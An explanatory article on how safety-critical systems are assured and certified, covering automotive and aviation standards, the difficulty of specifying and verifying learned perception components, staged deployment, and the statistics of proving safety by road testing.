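# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: assurance before release and the staging of deployment

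## Safety-critical systems and how they are approved

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. Assurance is the work of giving others justified confidence in such a system. In some industries an authority must then formally approve the result. This approval is called certification. These methods have a good record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

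These methods were developed for parts that people specify in writing and then build or program line by line. With machine learning, developers instead fit a part's behaviour to data. Such parts, called learned components here, already drive cars and read medical scans, and they are entering aircraft.

### Hazard, risk and operating conditions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car braking hard on a clear motorway. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can both rank high. The International Organization for Standardization uses both definitions in its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, usually an hour or a mile.

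Aviation engineers distinguish failures from errors. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake someone made in a requirement or a program, and it may be present from the first day but have no effect until particular circumstances trigger it. Hardware problems are mostly failures, but software problems are mostly errors, so a failure rate for software is hard to state.

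No system has zero risk, so engineers count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level varies with the use and the era. People accept more risk from a military aircraft than from an airliner, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than any passenger would today. A judgement that a system is safe also applies only under stated conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, users) in which it is designed to work. For a driver assistance system, the domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather.

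### One braking function, from hazard to test

In conventional automatic emergency braking, a radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. A control unit, running code written entirely by programmers, divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision, and it commands the brakes when that time drops below a threshold.

Engineers usually develop such a function using the V-model. The left arm of the V goes down from the whole vehicle through requirements and design to the code, and the right arm goes back up through tests, with each level of testing matched to the level of design opposite it. The arrangement is meant to catch mistakes early, since those found late cost far more to fix.

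The hazard analysis is at the top left. The engineers work through the ways the function could go wrong. The car might not brake when it needs to, brake when nothing is there, or brake too little, too much or too late. Suppose they settle on two hazards, unwanted hard braking and failure to brake when needed.

Engineers next decide how much rigour each hazard needs. For cars, the usual reference is ISO 26262, a voluntary industry standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers score each hazardous event for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, up to 4), severity (up to 3) and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm, up to 3). The sum gives the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a sum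 of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, and 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. If the sum is 6 or below, or any score is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

With illustrative scores, unwanted braking gets 4 for exposure because motorway driving is common, 3 for severity because a high-speed collision from behind can kill, and 3 for controllability because the driver behind can seldom avoid it. The total is 10, which is ASIL D. Missing braking might also score 3 for severity, but only 2 for exposure, because emergencies are rare, and 2 for controllability, because an attentive driver can usually brake instead. The total is 7, which is ASIL A. Once the level of automation allows the person to stop watching the road, controllability generally goes to 3, and missing braking rises to ASIL B even though the braking system is unchanged.

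Other industries use similar grades. IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety equipment, has safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights at a junction could need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. A higher level requires more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on the design.

The requirements come next, and *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes them as a chain of refinements. Each hazard leads to a safety goal, here "the car must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear". The goal leads to functional requirements, such as "a full brake command needs two independent distance measurements that agree". Those lead to technical requirements for particular parts, which split into hardware and software requirements. A software requirement at the end of the chain might be "the brake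 routine outputs zero if the two distances differ by more than two metres". Programmers then design and write the routine.

On the right arm of the V, unit tests check each piece of code against its own requirements and design. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that these tests must also reach sufficient structural coverage, meaning that they run enough of the code. For the brake routine, a tester would enter distances of 1.9 metres and then 2.1 metres, check both outputs, and confirm that the two cases together ran both branches. Larger tests follow on the assembled software, on the control unit, and finally on a car on a track, where testers check whether the safety goal is met.

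Tracing connects the arms. A reviewer can start from the requirement "must not brake hard on a clear road", follow the links down to one line of code, and find the test that ran it. In a learned component, the links stop near the bottom because there is no line that implements the requirement, only a large set of fitted numbers.

### Harm without any fault

Suppose the braking function passes every check, but on a bend the system mistakes a metal road sign for a vehicle and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. The radar was working correctly, and the code met its requirements.

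According to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it caused by faults. IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 descends, also deals with faults. ISO 21448 covers the harm that remains when everything works as built but the function is still inadequate. The specification may have omitted something, such as an uncommon road sign, or the technology may fall short, as when a sensor's range is too short. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that he needs to watch.

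ISO acknowledges that functional inadequacies could be considered systematic faults, but it treats them separately because the remedies differ. Engineers can check for faults against a finite list of requirements, whereas an inadequate function may be dangerous in a situation that nobody wrote down. ISO 21448 therefore has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and its 2022 edition added a clause on the period after customers have the function. ISO also says that poor perception, fragility to changed inputs and unexpected decisions matter most in functions that use machine learning.

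### Two numbers for "safe enough"

Civil aviation has the best-known target. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. This limit comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration describes one accepted way to meet its rule for large aeroplanes. The limit is one in ten million for conditions that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and one in a hundred thousand for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

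The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to each failure condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. That goal is divided by 100, the approximate number of conditions on a large aircraft assumed to be capable of causing a fatal accident.

Engineers calculate a failure rate of one per billion flight hours from the failure rates of parts and from redundancy, rather than flying a billion hours to measure it. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about one in 10 billion. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It also tells designers to assume that any single element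 will fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the result is not catastrophic.

Design errors do not fit this arithmetic, because two copies of the same faulty program fail together. For these errors the FAA relies on "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the errors have been found and corrected. So even in aviation, confidence in software comes largely from how it was written and checked. The FAA says its numbers supplement engineering judgement and do not replace it.

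In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, or 36,640 deaths, down from 1.19 in 2024. The rate covers every cause of crash and includes pedestrians as well as people in cars. No rule sets it as a target, but it is the natural benchmark for a machine that replaces a human driver.

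The US rate of road deaths per 100 million miles also varies considerably. It was 1.08 in 2014 and 1.38 in 2021, and state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. "As safe as a human driver" therefore means little unless the place and the type of road are specified. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 national rate is one death in about 3 million hours of driving. This should be compared with aviation's figure of 10 million hours for all systems on the aircraft, not its figure of a billion hours. The units still differ, because the road rate counts deaths and the aviation figure counts accidents, which can each kill hundreds.

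### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It explains why the requirements, test results and calculations together show this. For the braking function, the top claim might be that the car will not brake dangerously on motorways in the design domain. Narrower claims would support it: the two radars fail independently, the routine rejects readings that disagree, and the system does not mistake roadside metal for cars. Tests, analyses, mathematical checks and sometimes expert opinion would support each narrower claim.

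UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around safety cases and requires evidence and reasoning for every claim. This structure lets critics see which claims are weak. A safety case applies only to the setting it states, so a sound case for driving on motorways in daylight does not show that the same car is safe in a city at night.

### How developers train a learned component

A camera and a neural network could replace the radar rule. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. In supervised learning, the most common method for setting those numbers, developers collect images, and people mark the vehicles and pedestrians in each. The network predicts the markings for each image, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the marked answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The algorithm repeats this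 across the whole collection many times. The developers then test the network on images they kept out of training.

A machine learning system can learn to recognize pedestrians from examples without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. According to the National Academies, the training examples take the place of the written specification, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

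### Exposing people by degrees

An incomplete specification is a reason to be careful about who is exposed to the system first. Developers can limit that exposure in several ways and often combine them.

Shadow mode means running a new system on live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. A braking network can run in cars that people drive, logging every moment at which it would have braked. A model that reads scans can process a hospital's images while the radiologists report without seeing its outputs. The new system cannot hurt anyone this way, but because the driver controls the car, the log cannot show how the traffic behind would have reacted if the network had controlled the brakes.

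In supervised operation, the system acts and a person stands ready to overrule it. The industry's levels of driving automation are based largely on who monitors the road. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but the user must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system handles emergencies itself within the limited conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it does so without those limits. A trained safety driver in a test car is also a supervisor, whatever level the developer is aiming for. Supervision protects people only to the extent that the supervisor pays attention, and a system's clean safety record under supervision is partly due to the supervisor.

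A restricted operational design domain confines the system to the conditions for which the evidence is strongest. For a self-driving car, these might be one mapped district, low speeds and dry weather. The restriction works only if a detector reliably identifies when the car is leaving the domain. If that detector is a learned component, it will make its own errors, as the National Academies point out.

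A developer can limit deployment to a small number of vehicles or hospitals. For vehicles, this does not change the risk per mile, but driving fewer miles reduces the expected harm if the developer has misjudged that risk. It also slows learning, because rare events take longer to appear. In a staged release, the developer expands deployment in steps, each conditional on evidence from the previous one.

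In the V model, deployment comes at the end, whereas in concurrent development and deployment the developer keeps changing the system while it is in service, using data from its operation. The National Academies describe such an "outer loop" and consider it necessary for systems that work in open surroundings, where new kinds of vehicle or disease will keep appearing. The system flags something unfamiliar, and engineers collect examples, retrain the component, adjust whatever depends on it, and release it again. Each pass changes the component a little, so the earlier evidence comes from a slightly different version.

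Release also cannot wait until the evidence is complete, because engineers cannot fully test in advance whether a system notices unfamiliar objects. They must use objects they already have that are unfamiliar to the system, and trust that these resemble the ones it will meet later. The same committee concludes that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Somebody therefore has to decide, on partial evidence, whether to let the system act for the first time, remove the supervisor, open a second city, or expand from fifty vehicles to five thousand. The developer and the regulator must work out what they need to know before each step, and how much of it they can learn only by taking the previous one.

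## Why learned components do not fit the approval process

Suppose the team from the braking example now wants the car to brake for pedestrians. They fit a camera and train a neural network to detect them. For each image, the network draws a box around every person it finds and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough and the box lies in the car's path, ordinary code applies the brakes. The hazard analysis at the top of the V is much the same as it was for the radar, and the two hazards are unwanted braking and failure to brake. The problems start lower in the V, where the engineers have to turn requirements into a design.

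### No written definition of a pedestrian

The higher-level requirements are easy to write. "The car must not hit a person crossing in front of it" is a safety goal, and "the detector must report every pedestrian within 60 metres" is a technical requirement. The next level would have to state which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian, and nobody can write that requirement. "An upright shape with two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user, a crouching child and a man whose head alone shows above a parked car. A looser rule would also count statues, billboards and reflections in shop windows. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that engineers often turn to machine learning because the task is hard to specify.

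That leaves the training images to serve as the detailed requirements. A reviewer can check whether a written requirement leaves anything out, but finding gaps in a collection of images is much harder. Suppose the team lists ten features that change how a pedestrian looks, such as light, weather, distance and clothing, and allows five values for each. That makes almost 10 million combinations, and none of them includes a feature that nobody listed, such as an open umbrella.

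Developers therefore assume smoothness. The National Academies informally describe this as meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between their labels. For example, a detector trained on people at noon and at dusk should also detect people in late afternoon. The committee adds that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this. The labels also contain mistakes. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a person, the training data in effect includes a false requirement that no person be detected there.

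### Weights that no requirement explains

In the radar function, a reviewer could follow a safety goal down to one line of code. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. Delseny and colleagues describe a network with eight layers of 300 units as moderate in size, and it has about 630,000 weights between those layers.

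Almost every weight in a neural network takes part in the answer for almost every image, so a reviewer cannot start from a requirement, such as one about wheelchair users, and find the weights that implement it. Nor can the reviewer start from a weight and find the requirement that justifies it, which is how reviewers of ordinary code catch behaviour that nobody asked for. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector could similarly rely on the pavements and zebra crossings around most of the people in its training images, and then miss someone walking along a motorway.

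Some learned models are easier to trace. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, and Delseny and colleagues note that these questions can serve as low-level requirements for the software. But the group lists even large collections of trees as inefficient on images, where neural networks do well, so the models a reviewer could trace are poor candidates for finding pedestrians.

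### Code coverage

For the most critical airborne software, the main standard, DO-178C, requires a demanding form of structural coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes its aim as testing all the conditions that contribute to a decision. For example, if a brake routine acts when the gap is short and the two radars agree, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests that do this exercise the logic the programmers wrote.

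The code that runs a neural network contains very little logic of that kind. It is a loop that multiplies, adds, replaces negative sums with zero and moves to the next layer. A single photograph runs every line, and it also exercises both sides of the main branch because some units produce negative sums and others positive ones. A tester could report full coverage after a handful of images and still know nothing about how the detector handles wheelchair users, because its behaviour depends on the weights.

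Testers could instead count the patterns of active units. Each unit either passes on a positive sum or outputs zero, so the network's 2,400 units have up to 2^2400 patterns, about 10^722. Many can never occur, but no test programme could work through the rest. With conventional code, testers avoid this problem by sorting inputs into classes that the code should treat alike. Any distance gap above two metres, for example, should make the radar routine output zero. Delseny and colleagues write that it is not yet clear how to define such classes for neural networks.

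### Averages and clustered misses

Developers usually report a detector's performance as an average. Suppose they test it on 10,000 images that each show one pedestrian, who is walking in 9,800 of them and using a wheelchair in the other 200. The detector misses 49 of the people walking and 100 of the wheelchair users, so it finds 98.5 percent of all pedestrians but only half of the wheelchair users.

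Training encourages this pattern because the algorithm reduces the average error. According to the National Academies, this tends to improve performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones, which is one reason current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. The committee also observes that researchers usually evaluate a model only on its accuracy at the task.

The average miss rate also changes with location. Near a rehabilitation hospital where one pedestrian in five uses a wheelchair, the same detector, unaltered, would miss 10.4 percent of pedestrians, up from 1.5 percent. The National Academies report that this often happens in medicine, when a veterans' or rural hospital adopts an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital.

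A moving car captures many images of each person, but consecutive images show the same person in the same light, so the network's errors on them are not independent. If it does not recognise the wheelchair user in the first image, it will probably fail on the next four as well. With a 1.5 percent chance of a miss per image, multiplying the five chances together would give less than a one in a billion chance of missing someone five times in a row, but that calculation wrongly assumes independence. Engineers make the same mistake when they multiply the failure rates of two channels that share a cause of failure.

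### Retraining

Retraining a pedestrian detector on more images of wheelchair users may help it find them but cause it to miss more children at dusk, because retraining adjusts weights that all its outputs share. Nobody can tell whether this has happened by inspecting the new weights. In ordinary code, when a programmer corrects how the program handles road signs, colleagues can list the parts that depend on the changed routine and retest them.

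Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, call it crucial to verify the performance of learned perception after every training or fine-tuning cycle. They write that a minor update should ideally not force developers to repeat major parts of the tests, but that developers need suitable methods to avoid this. If developers cannot confine the effect of a change, a small correction to the detector needs about as much testing as a new detector.

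### Seven challenges for certifiers

Delseny and colleagues set out to identify the obstacles certifiers would face. They came from companies and laboratories including Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF, and worked within DEEL, a French and Canadian research project on dependable machine learning. They considered only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, left out cybersecurity, and described their results as preliminary.

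The standards the group examined for cars, trains and aircraft contain no objectives for collecting data, labelling it or training a model. The European railway software standard, EN 50128, accepts artificial intelligence only at its lowest integrity level, SIL 0, and does not recommend it at any higher level. The group therefore asked what properties a learned component would need before anyone could certify it.

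They first searched the development process for choices that could introduce a fault, such as starting training with every weight at zero. They wanted to trace each fault to its effect on the safety of the whole system, but training is too opaque and complex for this, so they settled for judging how each choice affects intermediate properties, such as robustness.

One precedent is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that some aircraft positioning systems use to estimate position from noisy measurements. Its behaviour depends heavily on empirical data, and a dedicated standard, DO-229, sets out detailed tests for it based on precise statistics about satellite errors and the ionosphere. To copy this approach, standards bodies would have to write a separate standard for each learned function, and nobody has comparable statistics for everything that might step into a road. Commercial processors are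 another precedent, because they are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Aviation authorities accept them partly because they have been used widely and for a long time in many kinds of device. A detector built for one model of car has no such record when its maker first seeks approval.

The group drew seven challenges from this work: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Specifiability concerns the missing definition of a pedestrian, and data quality concerns the images used in its place. The untraceable weights make it harder for people to understand the model's behaviour (explainability) and to check that an implementation meets its requirements (verifiability).

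Probabilistic assessment is difficult because safety engineers and machine learning specialists often define the same concepts differently. The detector's 98.5 percent is a rate per test image, while a safety target is usually a rate per hour of operation. To convert between them, the team would need to know how often the car meets each kind of pedestrian and whether the misses are independent.

Local robustness means that similar inputs get equivalent answers, so a slight change in a few pixels should not cause a detector to miss a person. Global robustness means that the system does its job even when an input is abnormal or unknown. Resilience means that the system continues to operate after an error or fault. Engineers would normally add a second channel of a different design to achieve this, but the group expects that to be difficult with machine learning. For instance, two detectors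 trained on similar images may miss the same people.

The list barely covers retraining because the group considered only learning that ends before a system enters service. The group named maintainability as a desirable property but addressed it only marginally.

### What researchers have studied

Tambon and colleagues reviewed progress on these problems. They searched seven databases for papers on certifying machine learning, published between January 2015 and September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. The search returned 13,464 results, and they kept 217 after several rounds of screening. Only 14 of these proposed a way to directly certify a system with learned components. Most of the others dealt with a single problem, such as robustness or explanation, in a general setting. Tambon and colleagues concluded that no certification method for such systems existed. Standards bodies have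 since begun to write rules for learned components.

Many of the experiments also used images very different from street scenes. The most common datasets included MNIST, which contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR, which has colour pictures of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers like them because experiments on them are quick and need little computing power. A method that works on these pictures may not work on a camera image of a distant person half hidden by a van.

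Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were checking whether it was safe. For *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety*, they counted papers from 2015 to 2020 in 16 conferences and journals on safety, software engineering and machine learning. Of the 140 relevant papers, 38 included machine learning in the design of a safety-critical system, 36 studied the safety of systems with learned components, and 74 used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, with some papers in more than one category. The first two counts were nearly equal, so they did not find the gap they expected.

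The team then reasoned that many papers about applications never mention safety, so it searched two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport with machine learning terms alone. One had published no paper on the safety of learned components in six years, and the other only a couple. This result is weaker than it looks, because the team added these conferences after the first count had surprised them, and it searched them differently. Researchers may also send their safety work to safety conferences, and companies do not publish all their work. At most, the count shows that safety work was rare at two of the meetings where engineers presented learned driving functions.

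### What engineers report

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with eight people from five companies, including a carmaker and a telecommunications firm, and two academics who had worked in industry. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, checked the themes with a focus group of 13 people, and arrived at 17 challenges in six groups.

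Several of the challenges concern the link between written requirements and data. Six interviewees described a lack of requirements for the variety of the data or of criteria for when a dataset is complete. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A team could have a clear requirement to detect pedestrians and millions of images of them, but no rule for deciding whether the images satisfy the requirement. Four interviewees said there were no guidelines for choosing data, and the authors suggest that this may be because companies select it by poorly documented habits.

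Five interviewees said that the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models. One explained that ISO 26262 gives guidance on acceptable faults per hour for hardware, but prescribes only a process for software. A learned detector fits neither approach because it does not wear out as hardware does, yet it makes errors at some rate however carefully developers follow the process.

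These systems are opaque partly for commercial reasons. Four interviewees described the model as a black box, and one explained why: "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". A regulator or a customer could solve that by insisting on disclosure. But even with full disclosure, a reviewer would not know which weights implement which requirement.

*An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2022) draws on interviews with eight automotive specialists and lists nine challenges in changing a system already in service. Before each change, developers have to work out which parts it affects and which safety activities they must repeat. A hazard analysis alone takes several weeks to months, and even a slight adjustment to the speed range requires revising it. If a pedestrian safety function were allowed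 to work at higher speeds, the camera would need a longer range, and cars already sold would have to go to a workshop for new cameras. Because each analysis takes so much effort, companies may save up several changes and release them together, which delays the field data from each one.

Most of these burdens would apply to handwritten software too, but learned components add to them because developers retrain the components often and must then verify them again. The evidence is narrow, since the authors chose interviewees from their own industrial contacts and two of the three authors worked at Volvo Cars. They also relied on notes, which the interviewees later confirmed.

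The 2025 review by Nouri and colleagues draws on a wider range of sources. It combines academic papers with industry publications, including the voluntary safety reports that automated driving developers submit to the US road safety regulator, and sorts the problems into 11 clusters. Some of the papers propose data-driven development as an alternative to traditional requirements, but according to the review, nobody has yet explored data as a replacement for safety-related requirements at any level. Engineers still have to write requirements for the data itself and trace them through datasets and models. The company reports give little guidance on this. The report from Torc, an automated driving company, describes how it expands its operational design domain in steps but does not explain what happens to the safety requirements at each step.

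### Where the studies agree

The working group, the interviewees and the reviews place the main break in the chain of requirements at roughly the same level. Engineers can still write requirements for the car, the braking function and the detector as a whole. Below that level, data replace written requirements, and there is no accepted way to show that a set of images satisfies the requirement for the detector.

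There is less agreement about the remedy. Delseny and colleagues propose adapting the development process that existing standards assume. The National Academies want a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. They also want developers to redesign learned components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain, including its rare conditions.

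The seven publications are also not fully independent, because they come from about four groups of people. The DEEL project, which ran the French working group, also supported the review by Tambon and colleagues. The two studies of continuous deployment share three authors, and Heyn and colleagues work in the same city, Gothenburg.

All of them also deal with obstacles to approval, which may not be the causes of accidents. Engineers tend to report what takes up their time or delays a release, and researchers tend to publish on problems they can study cheaply. A company could spend months on every hazard analysis and never injure anyone. A detector with a high average score could keep missing wheelchair users without any interviewee mentioning it, because nobody had measured its performance on them separately. Investigators would have to trace individual crashes to their causes to find out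 which obstacle does the most harm. Even developers can find this difficult. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that when the system behaves wrongly, the team cannot tell whether the error lay in classification, planning or execution.

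## How much testing would prove a system safe

Reviewers cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements, but they could drive the finished car and count the deaths it causes. If the car goes far enough without causing a death, that record is evidence of safety.

### The length of a failure-free test

Let λ be the highest failure rate an assessor will accept, in failures per mile. A car with exactly that rate has a chance of 1 − λ of getting through one mile without a failure and a chance of (1 − λ)^n of getting through n miles. For small λ, the second figure is very close to e^(−λn). This is the chance that a car on the borderline passes the test by luck, and a worse car has a smaller chance. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence makes the test long enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent. With C for the confidence, solving e^(−λn) = 1 − C gives the length of the test:

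n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate, a car must drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate.

In 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, close to the 2025 rate. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate, a self-driving system would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for which the same formula gives about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need some 820 years.

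A 95 percent confidence level means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the car is 95 percent likely to be safe.

The formula also holds only if the failure rate stays constant, one mile's outcome does not affect the next, and the test roads resemble the roads the car will use later. If the developer retrains the detector halfway through, the first half of the miles tested the old version. Researchers have methods for carrying some of the evidence across versions, but the formula does not include them.

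ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a fault, contains the same formula in an annex. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example, in which unwanted emergency braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If the system brakes wrongly during the test, it fails. Depending on how severe the event could be, the developer may then have to change the system and begin a new test. Testers may not simply drive further, because extending every failed test gives a bad system extra chances to pass. They can plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but at the US death rate that raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

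### Showing that a car is better than a human driver

The best-known use of this arithmetic for cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. They also concluded that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence.

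The required distance rises steeply when the aim is to show an improvement, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Suppose a car really is 20 percent safer than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the car about 44. Chance typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck at 95 percent confidence. A test of that length would detect the improvement only about half the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 11 billion miles.

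A trade-press account, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives RAND's figure for this 20 percent improvement as 500 billion miles, or 225 years. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover only about 5 billion miles in that time, so the mileage is probably a hundred times too large.

Some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence that they have achieved it. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli in a separate paper, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues summarise it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Littlewood and Strigini called this level "ultra-high reliability". The argument does not depend on machine learning, but it matters more for learned components because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, these components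 rule out most of the established ways of gaining assurance without operating the system.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Developers usually have other evidence before testing starts, and Bayesian inference is a way to include it. The assessor begins with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, then raises the probability of the rates that fit the test results and lowers the others. Few people can justify a complete prior, and when a test has produced no failures, the shape of the prior they chose can determine the answer.

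Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini helped develop, requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below this goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test results are included.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem. In their example, a developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver but wants to claim only that it is at least as safe as one. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets the stricter goal. If nobody dies in the test, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that confidence puts 90 percent of the probability on a car that barely meets the stricter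 goal and 10 percent on a car barely worse than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to finish the test without a death.

Write θ for the starting confidence, p for the human death rate and ε for the goal. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

A starting confidence of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1. The driving therefore has to raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1, which takes about 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues also report that a starting confidence of 10 percent raises the distance to 476 million miles. The other two rows below come from their formula.

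| Starting confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence | Chance that a car only as safe as a human driver covers them without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million | 0.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 273 million | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 69 million | 47 percent |
| 95 percent | none | 100 percent |

Driving the 69 million miles without a death raises the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 percent. A car no safer than a human driver would complete the same test without a death almost half the time. The saving of more than 200 million miles comes from the assessor's initial confidence, and an assessor who started at 95 percent would not need to test at all.

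The claim depends on where the 90 percent came from. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Among similar systems that passed similar checks, the share that turned out to be free of safety faults would then give the starting confidence. Nuclear protection systems may have a history to draw on, but driverless cars are too new to have much of one. A stopping system also helps only if something triggers it, so even a verified one would not protect a wheelchair user whom no sensor channel has recognised.

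The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor never said how far below the goal the rate might lie. A single death greatly increases the required distance. A pessimist can suppose that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10^15 miles. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal, one death raises the distance their formula requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

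### When the log says only "failure"

An assessor can also misjudge a system's safety by using a record with too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

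They started with 90 percent confidence that the monitor errs less than about once in 9 billion decisions, and calculated how many decisions without an error would give 95 percent confidence in a looser limit. The missing detail made no difference as long as there were no errors. They then calculated how many more correct decisions it would take to restore the confidence lost after one failure.

After a first clean run of about 900 billion decisions, an assessor with the unlabelled log needed on the order of 10 billion more. With the labelled log, the assessor needed about 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many. The labelled figure assumes the assessor has evidence that neither kind of mistake can be rarer than one in 10^15 decisions. If the assessor can set a minimum rate only for the two kinds combined, confidence drops to zero after the first labelled failure and never recovers.

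A more detailed record can leave the assessor less confident. If the log shows that the monitor allowed something dangerous, a pessimist can argue that a good monitor would practically never make that particular mistake, so this monitor must be a bad one. A log that does not label the type of mistake cannot support that argument, because even a good monitor must make some mistake eventually. An assessor with the unlabelled log would therefore reach an optimistic answer using a method he calls conservative, since the method is conservative only relative to the evidence and model he gives it. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of mistakes and use the lowest.

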